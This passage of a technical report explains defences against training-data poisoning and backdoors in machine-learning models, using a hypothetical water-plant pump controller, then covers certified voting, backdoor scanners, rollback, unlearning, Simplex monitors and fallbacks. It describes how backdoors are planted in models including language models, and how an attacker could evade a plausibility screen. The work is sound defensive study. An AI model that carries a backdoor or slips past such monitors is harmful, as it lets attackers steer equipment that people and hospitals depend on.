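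Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so some would probably do better with tuning. They also tested the defences only on images. A water plant therefore can't use the figures to decide which defence to buy, but they are a good reason to ask a supplier for results on the plant's own data.

### What a fair test reports

The pump model retrains in seconds, so the plant can afford a thorough test on an isolated copy. The report should include:

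- the number of corrupted records as well as the poisoning rate, at several levels, with both one year and ten years of clean history
- the attack success rate beside the same figure for an untouched model, with a definition of success and the number of attempts allowed
- clean accuracy with the defence switched on, both with and without an attack
- results for the easiest and most harmful targets separately from the average
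- the spread of results over repeated training runs
- the time and computing power the defence needs

Testing one model on many inputs cannot replace repeated training, because *SilentCall*'s results varied considerably between otherwise identical runs. If an attack fails in all of 20 independent retrainings, its true success rate across retrainings could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 failures with no successes, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

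The test also needs an attacker who knows the defence. Suppose the plant screens new records with the plausibility rule that compares changes in the tank level with the flow of water. The screen might reject 95% of the random false levels that testers insert. But an attacker who had read the rule would add a constant offset to the levels, which the rule misses, so the 95% figure applies only to careless attackers and accidental errors.

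The testers should receive the screening code, its thresholds and the retraining schedule, and have time to adapt after a failed attempt. They should report how much of this they had and how many person-hours they spent. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of resilience if the team gave up after an afternoon than if it worked for a month. Even a month of failed attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody tried, which would take a mathematical proof.

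## Guaranteed limits on poisoning, and recovery from it

A proof of resilience has to cover every attack up to a stated size. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by replacing one model with a vote among many. Proofs of this kind are still weak or computationally demanding for most systems, so operators also need ways to scan finished models for backdoors and to recover when poisoning succeeds.

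### Splitting the data and taking a vote

To use this method, the plant would divide its training records into *k* groups, train a separate model on each, and follow the recommendation that gets the most votes. The rule that assigns each record to a group may use only that record's contents, so that adding or deleting one record changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, with sorted records and fixed random seeds. Otherwise a model's vote could change even though its group had not.

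Suppose *n*₁ models vote for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up. The worst that one change can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After *r* changes, the lead is still at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that provably cannot alter the result:

certified radius = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *b*) / 2, rounded down,

where *b* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one.

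Suppose 50 pump models cast 34 votes for "hold", 16 for "raise" and none for "lower". The lead is 18, so nine changes could produce a tie at 25 votes each. If ties go to "hold", the radius is nine. If they go to "raise", the formula gives 8.5, which rounds down to eight.

Those figures count added or deleted records. Altering a record counts as two changes because it deletes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different group. A radius of eight or nine therefore covers only four altered records. It would cover eight or nine if the plant grouped records by timestamp and the attacker couldn't change the timestamps, because an altered record would then stay in its group.

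The choice of groups matters even more for the misreading level sensor, which corrupted about 26,000 records in one summer. If the plant scatters those records across 50 groups, every model learns from some of them and the guarantee no longer protects the result. With ten years of data, the plant could instead train one model per calendar year, so the bad summer would affect only one vote in ten. A result of eight votes to two would survive the corruption of any two years, or three if the winner also wins ties. But an intruder with access to the whole archive could alter one record in each year, and the guarantee would cover only two or three of those altered records.

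The radius measures how hard a recommendation is to change, not whether it is right. If most of the models learned the same mistake from clean data, the vote would be wrong but still have a large radius.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy combines the two requirements:

Certified accuracy at radius *r* = test cases that the system gets right with a certified radius of at least *r* / all test cases

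At *r* = 0, this measure is ordinary accuracy. It is cautious because it allows for a different set of *r* changes for each test case, whereas a real attacker has to use one poisoned data set against all of them.

Levine and Feizi tested their method on three image datasets. The training times below are for one graphics processor, although the groups can train in parallel.

| Training images | Models | Ordinary accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Radius at which certified accuracy is 50% | Total training time |
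|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| 39,209 road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

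The radius cannot exceed *k*/2, so a large radius needs many models. But each extra model leaves fewer examples for the others, which makes their votes less reliable. On the digits, which are easy to learn, 3,000 models gave a slightly larger radius than 1,200. On the photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the radius.

These were the first certificates against an attacker who can add or remove arbitrary training examples, but for photographs they covered only nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%. The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only the labels, because all the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models each, the label-only version scored 89.0% on the photographs before any attack and the general version scored 44.5%. The label-only version kept a certified accuracy of 50% with up to 392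 labels changed.

Splitting a year of the plant's records into 50 groups would give each model about 2,100. That may be enough for ordinary days, but only about 105 of the year's records describe a burst main on a hot evening. Each model would get roughly two of them, so the votes would be least reliable on those evenings.

Large language models are a much worse fit. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed 250 documents, and a guarantee against 250 added documents requires at least 500 models that all agree. Each would train on 1/500 of the text. If the full training set suits a model with 13 billion parameters, each share suits one with about 26 million. All 500 models would have to run for every answer, and free-text answers rarely match exactly, which makes them hard to count as votes.

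Starting every model from the same pretrained one would solve the data shortage, but poison in the pretraining data could then affect every vote. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies predictions only against poison in the few examples used to adapt an existing model to a new task. That could suit a plant that trusts its supplier's model but not its own records.

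### Proofs for a single model

Other researchers want guarantees for a single model trained in the ordinary way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a method that calculates, after each training step, a range for each parameter that must contain its value, whatever the attacker did within the permitted limits. If no values in the final ranges would change a prediction, poisoning within those limits cannot have changed it. However, the ranges tend to widen with each step and may become too wide to prove anything.

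In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) removed this looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. For a linear model trained on 100 points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still produced a valid limit but couldn't confirm that it was exact. The older range-based methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy in these experiments.

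The proof also holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data. These recent results can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures, because they cover different models and attacks. For a plant with a small model, voting is still the more practical choice.

Exact limits are hard to compute even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier can fit all the labels and also give one test case the attacker's preferred answer. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

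Their tool therefore computes lower and upper bounds on the number. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. This is valid because a successful set of changes must include enough changes in every part. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test case with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts the original examples that the classifier gets wrong. This count is an upper bound because changing those examples' labels would be enough for the attack to succeed.

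| Task | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a handwritten 0 from a 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Approving loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Predicting income from census data | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The gaps are wide, and an average can also hide weak cases. For the census data, the median lower bound was zero, although 5% of test cases had lower bounds above 500. Changing only two labels was enough to get one handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

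Neither bound is exactly the number of label changes a real attacker would need. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that made up the upper bound and retrained, the census classifier gave the attacker's answer in only about a third of cases. The lower bound can be too high, because the definition requires a classifier that fits every label, while real training tolerates some misfits. On noisy data, an attacker might therefore succeed with fewer changes than the lower bound, so the bound is not a certified radius for the model the plant trains.

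### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A plant that buys its model may never see the training data, so it can't use any of these proofs, but it can still scan the finished model for backdoors. The largest test of such scanners was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. NIST trained sets of clean and backdoored models and kept some secret. Research teams submitted scanners, which NIST ran on the secret models.

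*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of scanner. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and needs no inputs, but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces a particular output. It was probably the more successful approach, but it takes far more computing and assumes a small, consistent trigger.

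The best trigger-inversion scanners had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers, and 0.99 on models that detect malicious Android apps. On models that detect malicious network traffic, the closest of these tasks to protecting a control network, the AUROC was only 0.71. Two teams scored 1.00 in the 2024 round on language models.

That perfect score depended on how NIST chose the models. Every backdoor in the round had a fixed phrase as its trigger and worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best scanners, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical scanner's AUROC by less than 0.05. But less reliable backdoors still matter,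 because an attacker who can try the trigger every five minutes doesn't need it to work 95% of the time.

False alarms were another persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Such an alarm may still be worth investigating, because an attacker can exploit a natural shortcut too. The programme did not cover AI agents or language models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

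Scanning is easier when the supplier has fine-tuned a known public model, because the scanner can examine only what the fine-tuning changed. The plant should therefore ask for the name and hash of the original model. Before trusting a clean result, the plant could also test the scanner on its own small models with planted backdoors, including some that don't always work.

### Going back to a trusted version

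If the plant has kept numbered copies of its model, reverting to an earlier one may take only minutes, but choosing the right copy is harder. Suppose the plant retrains on the first of each month, an intruder starts altering records on 10 June, and an operator notices strange advice on 20 August. The July and August models both learned from corrupted records, so the plant has to go back to the one from 1 June. If it went by the date of the first bad advice, it would restore the August model, which contains the backdoor.

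The intruder may also have started earlier than anyone realises. The nightly hashes held by the hospital would not reveal readings that were already false when the plant logged them. If the backdoor came with the supplier's original model, every saved version has it.

An old model may also fit present conditions poorly, for instance if the town has grown since June. The plant should test it on recent data from a source that the attacker couldn't reach. Reverting the model doesn't clean the records, so the plant also has to suspend automatic retraining, or next month's model will learn the backdoor again.

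### Retraining when some of the poison is unknown

Retraining without any of the corrupted data removes its influence. *Delta-Influence* (2024) and related work concentrate on the harder problem of finding all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the defenders knew 80% of the manipulated examples and left them out, retraining did not remove the harmful effects. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger again from the remaining examples.

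If a backdoor needs only 250 examples and the attacker inserts 2,000, a clean-up that finds 80% leaves 400, still enough for the backdoor to work. The plant would do better to discard everything from the suspect period and source, even if most of it is sound. Losing a summer of sound records would make the model less accurate on hot evenings, but the plant can measure that loss, whereas it can't easily measure how much poison remains after a clean-up.

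### Removing the poison without retraining

Retraining the pump model takes seconds, but retraining a large language model can take months. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to try to remove the influence of chosen examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods on an easy version of the task, in which each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, and no method consistently matched retraining.

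How well a method worked depended on what the poison did. In one test, 750 poisoned images cut the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, while a model retrained without them scored 89.2%. Continuing to train on the clean images brought accuracy back to 87.7%. But the same method usually failed to remove targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy stayed high. A plant that checked only accuracy after such a repair could put a poisoned model back into service. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced the model's accuracy in this test to that of random guessing.

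Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair may not move them back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean data barely affects, so more training on clean data would do little to undo the change.

They also developed a stricter check for whether unlearning has worked. Before training, the tester adds faint random noise to some of the examples, using a different pattern for each, and keeps a copy of the patterns. After unlearning, the tester measures whether the model still responds more strongly to those patterns than to fresh noise. Most methods looked successful on a standard privacy test, but this check found traces remaining after all of them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word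 "unlearning", also describes poisoning as a useful test because it examines the model's behaviour, not just whether the model repeats particular training examples.

Other results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier poisoned with false labels or a backdoor, and found that its effectiveness varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when defenders had identified only 10% of the manipulated examples. This method weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

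However, success in removing a simple backdoor is not good evidence that a method can remove a subtle one. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods deteriorate quickly once defenders know less than 80% of the poison. New methods continue to appear, including *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), but Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved. Approximate unlearning has no advantage over retraining for the pump model, and for a large model in a critical function it is better as a temporary measure than as a final repair.

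### A proposed measure of recovery

Pawelczyk and colleagues limit recovery by computing budget, but an operator also needs to know how long recovery takes. One way to measure this would be the time to a verified clean model:

time to a verified clean model = time to find the corrupted data + time to rebuild the model + time to test the replacement

This proposed metric is not an established one. It would measure the time from the first confirmed sign of poisoning until a replacement passes tests that the plant fixed in advance. At the plant, finding the bad records might take three days, retraining one minute and testing one day. Faster retraining would barely shorten the total, while better record-keeping could save days. For a large language model, retraining could easily take the longest.

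The meaning of "verified" depends on whether the plant's operators know the trigger. If they do, they can check that it affects the replacement no more than it affects a model trained without the poisoned data. If they don't, they can only scan the replacement and document which data they left out, which is a weaker result that they should report separately.

A drill would make the measure more reliable. An outside engineer could poison an isolated copy of the training records, raise an alarm and time the plant's response. Since the engineer knows what the poison was, drills would also show how often the plant declares a model clean when it isn't. The slowest drills would give a realistic idea of how long the plant must be able to run the pump without the model.

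## Falling back to a safe state or a simpler system

While engineers investigate or rebuild the pump model, the plant needs another way to control the pump. It could switch to a second controller as good as the first, follow a fixed daily schedule, or stop the pump. The right choice depends on the fault, how much water is in the tank, and how quickly the plant can make the change.

### Stopping, running with less, and running in full

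Engineers use terms such as "fail-safe" loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) distinguishes them by whether the system still provides its function after a fault and whether it performs as well as it would have without one.

| Response to a fault | Function | Performance | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Continues | At least normal | A second controller of equal quality takes over |
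| Fail-degraded | Continues | Below normal | The pump follows a fixed daily schedule |
| Fail-safe | Stops | None | The pump stops while the tank is full enough |
| Fail-unsafe | Continues or stops | Any | The tank drains or overflows |

In the first three rows the system stays in a safe state, which the taxonomy defines as one that poses no unreasonable risk.

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. A second controller makes the plant fail-operational if the model's computer crashes, but not if both controllers read the same faulty level sensor. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but even then, a single fault that the design doesn't cover invalidates the label for the whole system. A supplier who calls a product fail-operational should therefore list the faults the claim covers.

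A stopped pump is a safe state only for a limited time, because somebody has to restart it before the tank falls to the hospital's reserve. Suppose the tank contains 1,000 cubic metres of water, of which the hospital needs 400 in reserve. If the pump stops while the town draws 10 cubic metres a minute, the tank will fall to the reserve in an hour. If a burst main triples the outflow, that will take only 20 minutes.

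*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives similar examples from robotics. An immediate stop may suit a robot arm bolted to the floor, but it could be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a person. An automated car that can't finish its trip enters a "minimal risk condition". According to the 2021 taxonomy, this condition isn't necessarily safe. Stopping in a tunnel may be the best option available and still leave the car in danger.

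### Handing over the doubtful cases

A model can also keep working and pass on only the cases it is unsure about, which is called abstention. For *n* test cases, let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the model handles case *i* and 0 if it abstains, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

Coverage = Σ *g*ᵢ / *n*

Selective risk = Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *g*ᵢ

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pump recommendations are harmful. The plant sends the 100 least confident ones to an operator, and 15 of the harmful ones are among them. Coverage is 90%, and selective risk falls from 2% to 5/900, or 0.56%. Whether the plant is any safer depends on the operator. If the operator makes harmful decisions in more than 15 of those 100 cases, following the model throughout would have been safer. These are also likely to be hard cases, so the operator's usual error rate is a poor estimate of their error rate here.

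The risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw it, the tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. The area under the curve is the average of these rates:

Area = (1/*n*) × Σₖ (wrong answers among the *k* most confident / *k*), for *k* = 1 to *n*

If a model gives five answers and only the least confident is wrong, the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.04. If only the most confident is wrong, the area is 0.46, although accuracy is 80% in both cases. A lower area is better, but it can come from high accuracy as well as from useful confidence scores. The area also averages over levels of coverage that nobody would choose. If the operators can review ten of the day's 288 recommendations, the plant should use the risk at 96.5% coverage. Abstention would not have helped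 on the hot evening, because the model was probably confident.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a guaranteed error rate. The tester takes *n* cases with known right answers that the model has not trained on. Each case gets a score, which is high if the model thought the right answer unlikely. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. In a new case, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold, and

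P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 cases and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. The right answer's score in a new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The plant could follow the model when the set contains only "hold", and call an operator when it contains both "hold" and "lower".

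This works for any model, however bad, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the test cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Test cases from the winter and a new case from a July evening don't meet this condition.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If a burst main on a hot evening accounts for one recommendation in 1,000, the model could be wrong every time without breaking a 95% guarantee. The 5% limit on errors also doesn't apply to just the recommendations that the plant follows. If 80% of the sets contain a single answer, all the errors could be among them, making the selective risk as high as 5/80, or 6.25%. Conformal researchers also call the 95% figure "coverage", but it is different from the share of cases the model handles.

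### The Simplex design

The Simplex design monitors the equipment rather than the model's confidence. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety is unproven, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one to use. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

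*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the equipment safe or make it safe again, and doesn't have to do everything the learned one does. A second copy of the learned model would be a poor fallback because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, duplication does not protect against design faults that the copies share.

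The proof makes different demands on each part:

- Nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller, but the rest of the proof must hold for any command it could give.
- For the safe controller, engineers must identify a region of states from which it always brings the equipment back to normal without passing through a dangerous state. This is its region of attraction.
- The monitor must switch while the equipment is still inside that region, even if the learned controller does its worst before the next check. It must also always finish its calculation in time.

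At the plant, the safe controller could be a rule that runs the pump at full speed when the tank is low. Suppose the pump can add 20 cubic metres a minute, and evening demand can reach 24 cubic metres a minute for up to an hour. The tank could lose 240 cubic metres even with the pump at full speed, so the rule has to take over while the tank still holds at least 640. The monitor checks only every five minutes, and the tank could lose another 120 cubic metres between checks if the model stopped the pump. The monitor therefore has to switch to the rule when the tank falls to 760 cubic metres.

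The hospital could run short if the engineers were too optimistic and set the switch at 600, but at 950 the rule would run the pump for much of the day and the model would save little electricity. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce this waste. Before the system runs, they prove that the safe controller works in a small core region, then extend the region by calculating which other states are certain to lead into the core. They do this separately for different operating conditions, so the monitor can use the region for the current conditions instead of one that covers the worst case everywhere.

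They tested the design on a wheeled robot that follows a path, in simulation and then on real hardware. The design kept the robot safe both when they injected faults and when the robot's main controller was a model trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

Jäger and colleagues also reviewed the alternatives. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but it can switch on and off rapidly near the limit and wear out the machinery. Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother control but is hard to prove safe, because the commands may cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into the obstacle.

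The weakest part of a Simplex proof is probably the assumption that the monitor receives the true state. If the level sensor reads 20 centimetres too high in a tank with a floor of 200 square metres, the tank holds 40 cubic metres less water than the monitor calculates, and the monitor will switch too late. The engineers can add 40 cubic metres to the threshold, but only if they know how large the sensor's error can be.

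### Is there enough time?

A fallback works only if

detection time + decision time + recovery time < time until the hazard causes harm.

Suppose the model keeps recommending "raise" when the tank needs no more water. The tank has room for another 400 cubic metres. The pump adds 20 a minute and the town draws 10, so the tank overflows in 40 minutes. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to sound an alarm, the operator takes 10 to decide what to do, and the pump takes 5 to slow down, the total is 30 minutes, which leaves a margin of 10 minutes.

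At night the town might draw only 5 cubic metres a minute. The tank then overflows in less than 27 minutes, before the pump has slowed down. Waiting for three alarms in a row to avoid false alarms would add ten minutes and use up the whole margin even during the day. The plant should therefore test the condition with the slowest plausible response and the fastest plausible hazard. Averages can be misleading. In the robot experiment, the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average.

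In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Their company, Trustly, uses a model to check payments for fraud. If an answer is due within 300 milliseconds and the system waits 100 milliseconds for each attempt, three failed attempts leave no time for a fallback. Running the fallback model alongside the main one solves this but needs more computing power, so they suggest doing it only for requests where a mistake would be expensive.

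The plant could save more time with a float switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, without waiting for the monitor or the operator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends this kind of local protection, which the learned system can't override. But the float switch protects only against overflow. If the tank were nearly empty, stopping the pump would make things worse.

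### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers deliberately break part of a test system and record what happens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests faults such as biased sensors, wrong timestamps, processing delays, lost network connections and low power. It sorts the results into four outcomes, depending on whether the system completed its task and whether it stayed safe. The main measure is

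Safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation / all trials.

Suppose that in 100 trials at the plant, the tank stays full enough in 73, but in three of those the pump raises the mains pressure above what the pipes can withstand. The safe-success rate is 70%. The other 27 trials should also be classified, because those in which the system noticed the problem and called an operator in time are safe failures, which are much better than letting the tank run dry.

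Testers should also break the fallback itself, because it may rarely run in ordinary operation. Trustly has a last-resort fraud model built into its main application for when every other model is unavailable. Polleti and colleagues report that fewer than one payment in ten million is exposed to that situation, so the company could go a long time without noticing that the model had stopped working. The last-resort model also scored 58.06% below the main model on a standard measure of how well a model picks out rare cases, while the other fallback models, each trained without one group of inputs, scored at most 9.09% lower. These figures concern lost money more than physical safety.

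### Driving without a sensor

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a fault. A gentle slope gives people time to react, which a sudden drop may not.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR to find objects around a car. With every sensor working, the detectors had a mean average precision of 66.9 to 68.9 out of 100. Without the cameras, they scored 56.2 to 59.2. Without LiDAR, they scored 0.0 even though the cameras still worked. This was partly because they relied too heavily on LiDAR.

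The team added a camera pathway that doesn't depend on LiDAR and trained it first. They then trained the whole system with LiDAR missing from a quarter of the examples and the cameras missing from another quarter. The resulting detectors scored 32.8 to 34.7 without LiDAR, and slightly better than before with all sensors working. A camera-only detector scored 32.6, so the fallback recovers roughly what the cameras can provide on their own. When the team left out the training examples with missing LiDAR, one detector scored only 5.2 without LiDAR, so a fallback may be almost useless if training doesn't include the failure it is meant to handle.

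They also simulated bad weather at five levels of severity. These are the scores for one of the three detectors, with a LiDAR-only detector for comparison:

| Severity | Fog, original | Fog, with fallback | Snow, original | Snow, with fallback | Snow, LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 65.5 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
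| 4 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 7.6 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Performance declines gracefully in fog. Heavy snow corrupts both sensors and every version fails, so the only sensible fallback is to stop driving before conditions get that bad. From severity 3, the original detector does slightly worse than the simpler one, and a crossover like this is a natural point to switch between systems.

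These results are only indirect evidence about safety. The score counts a missed pedestrian just ahead of the car the same as one farther away, and it doesn't measure whether the car would have stopped in time.

### When the average improves and the ambulance waits

In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) simulated a traffic-light controller that uses a language model to turn messages about emergency vehicles into priorities. If the language model fails, the controller keeps running without those priorities.

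| Runs in which the language model failed | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles | Vehicles let through per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 seconds | 76.8 seconds | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 seconds | 76.2 seconds | 10.15 |
| All | 72.4 seconds | 74.9 seconds | 10.31 |

The wait for emergency vehicles, which is the safety measure, tripled. A city that measured only the last two columns would conclude that the failure had improved the service. The 10% row also understates the problem because it averages over all the runs. An ambulance in a failed run would still wait about 72 seconds.

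Payra and colleagues also estimate that the share of emergency vehicles waiting less than a minute fell from 99.2% to 84.7%. Those percentages are less reliable than the averages, since neither corresponds to a whole number of the 50 observations that the analysis describes. The test was also easy, because no failure of the language model went undetected. If the language model gave priority to the wrong road, nothing in this design would trigger the fallback.

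### Degraded service at Bing

Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe how Microsoft's Bing search engine handles excess traffic. Each of its services used to cut back independently. In one incident, a spike lasting less than ten minutes lowered the relevance score of the results by 1.11 points. The share of repeated searches that gave the same results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

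Bing now moves the whole product between six states that its engineers have tested in advance, ranging from full service to heavily reduced service. During nine traffic surges in January 2026, the largest drop in relevance was 0.425 points, within the target of less than 0.5, and occurred at 2.38 times the usual peak load. Availability remained above 99.95%.

These figures measure availability and quality, not safety, because a slightly worse search result seldom hurts anyone. A shortage of computing capacity once forced Bing into reduced service every day for more than two weeks, and the good relevance scores hid the problem, so Risvik and colleagues now track how often, how deeply and for how long the service degrades. The same lesson applies to the plant, which should record the hours its pump spends on the fixed schedule, since a fallback that works well can hide a fault that needs repair.

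### The operator as fallback

Many designs end with a person taking over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that operators may lack the information, time or authority to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The ten minutes allowed for a decision at the water plant may be too short for someone who has not been following the tank.

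Controlled studies suggest that takeover times vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. A system designed around the median would give half the drivers too little time. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel without understanding the situation.

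Some skills seem to fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position. A pump operator would likewise remember how to raise the speed but might be out of practice at judging when to do it.

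Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference.

People may also fail to notice that they should take over. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. An operator who sees the model's advice before looking at the tank could also accept wrong advice.

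The plant can time its operators from the alarm to the correct pump setting in unannounced simulator drills. It can also have them run the pump by hand for one shift a week, which uses some extra electricity but keeps them in practice. If the slowest operators need 20 minutes to decide instead of 10, the total response takes 40 minutes and the tank overflows. In that case the operator can't be the fallback for this hazard, and the plant needs the float switch.

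## Preventing one failure from spreading to dependent functions

Control-room staff who can easily take over one water plant may be overwhelmed if they must take over ten during the same storm. Waymo had this problem with its San Francisco robotaxis during a large power cut on 20 December 2025. It had designed each car to request human help in uncertain situations, and too many cars did so at once.

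### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo reported the following week, in a public account titled *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It said a spike in requests had created a backlog, and the delays had added to congestion.

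Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The first signals failed around noon but caused the cars few problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its buildings had lost power. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

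Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Those stops total at least 53 hours. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some later reports seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

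*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes how stopped Waymos disrupted other services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third before more crews could get in. Stopped cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

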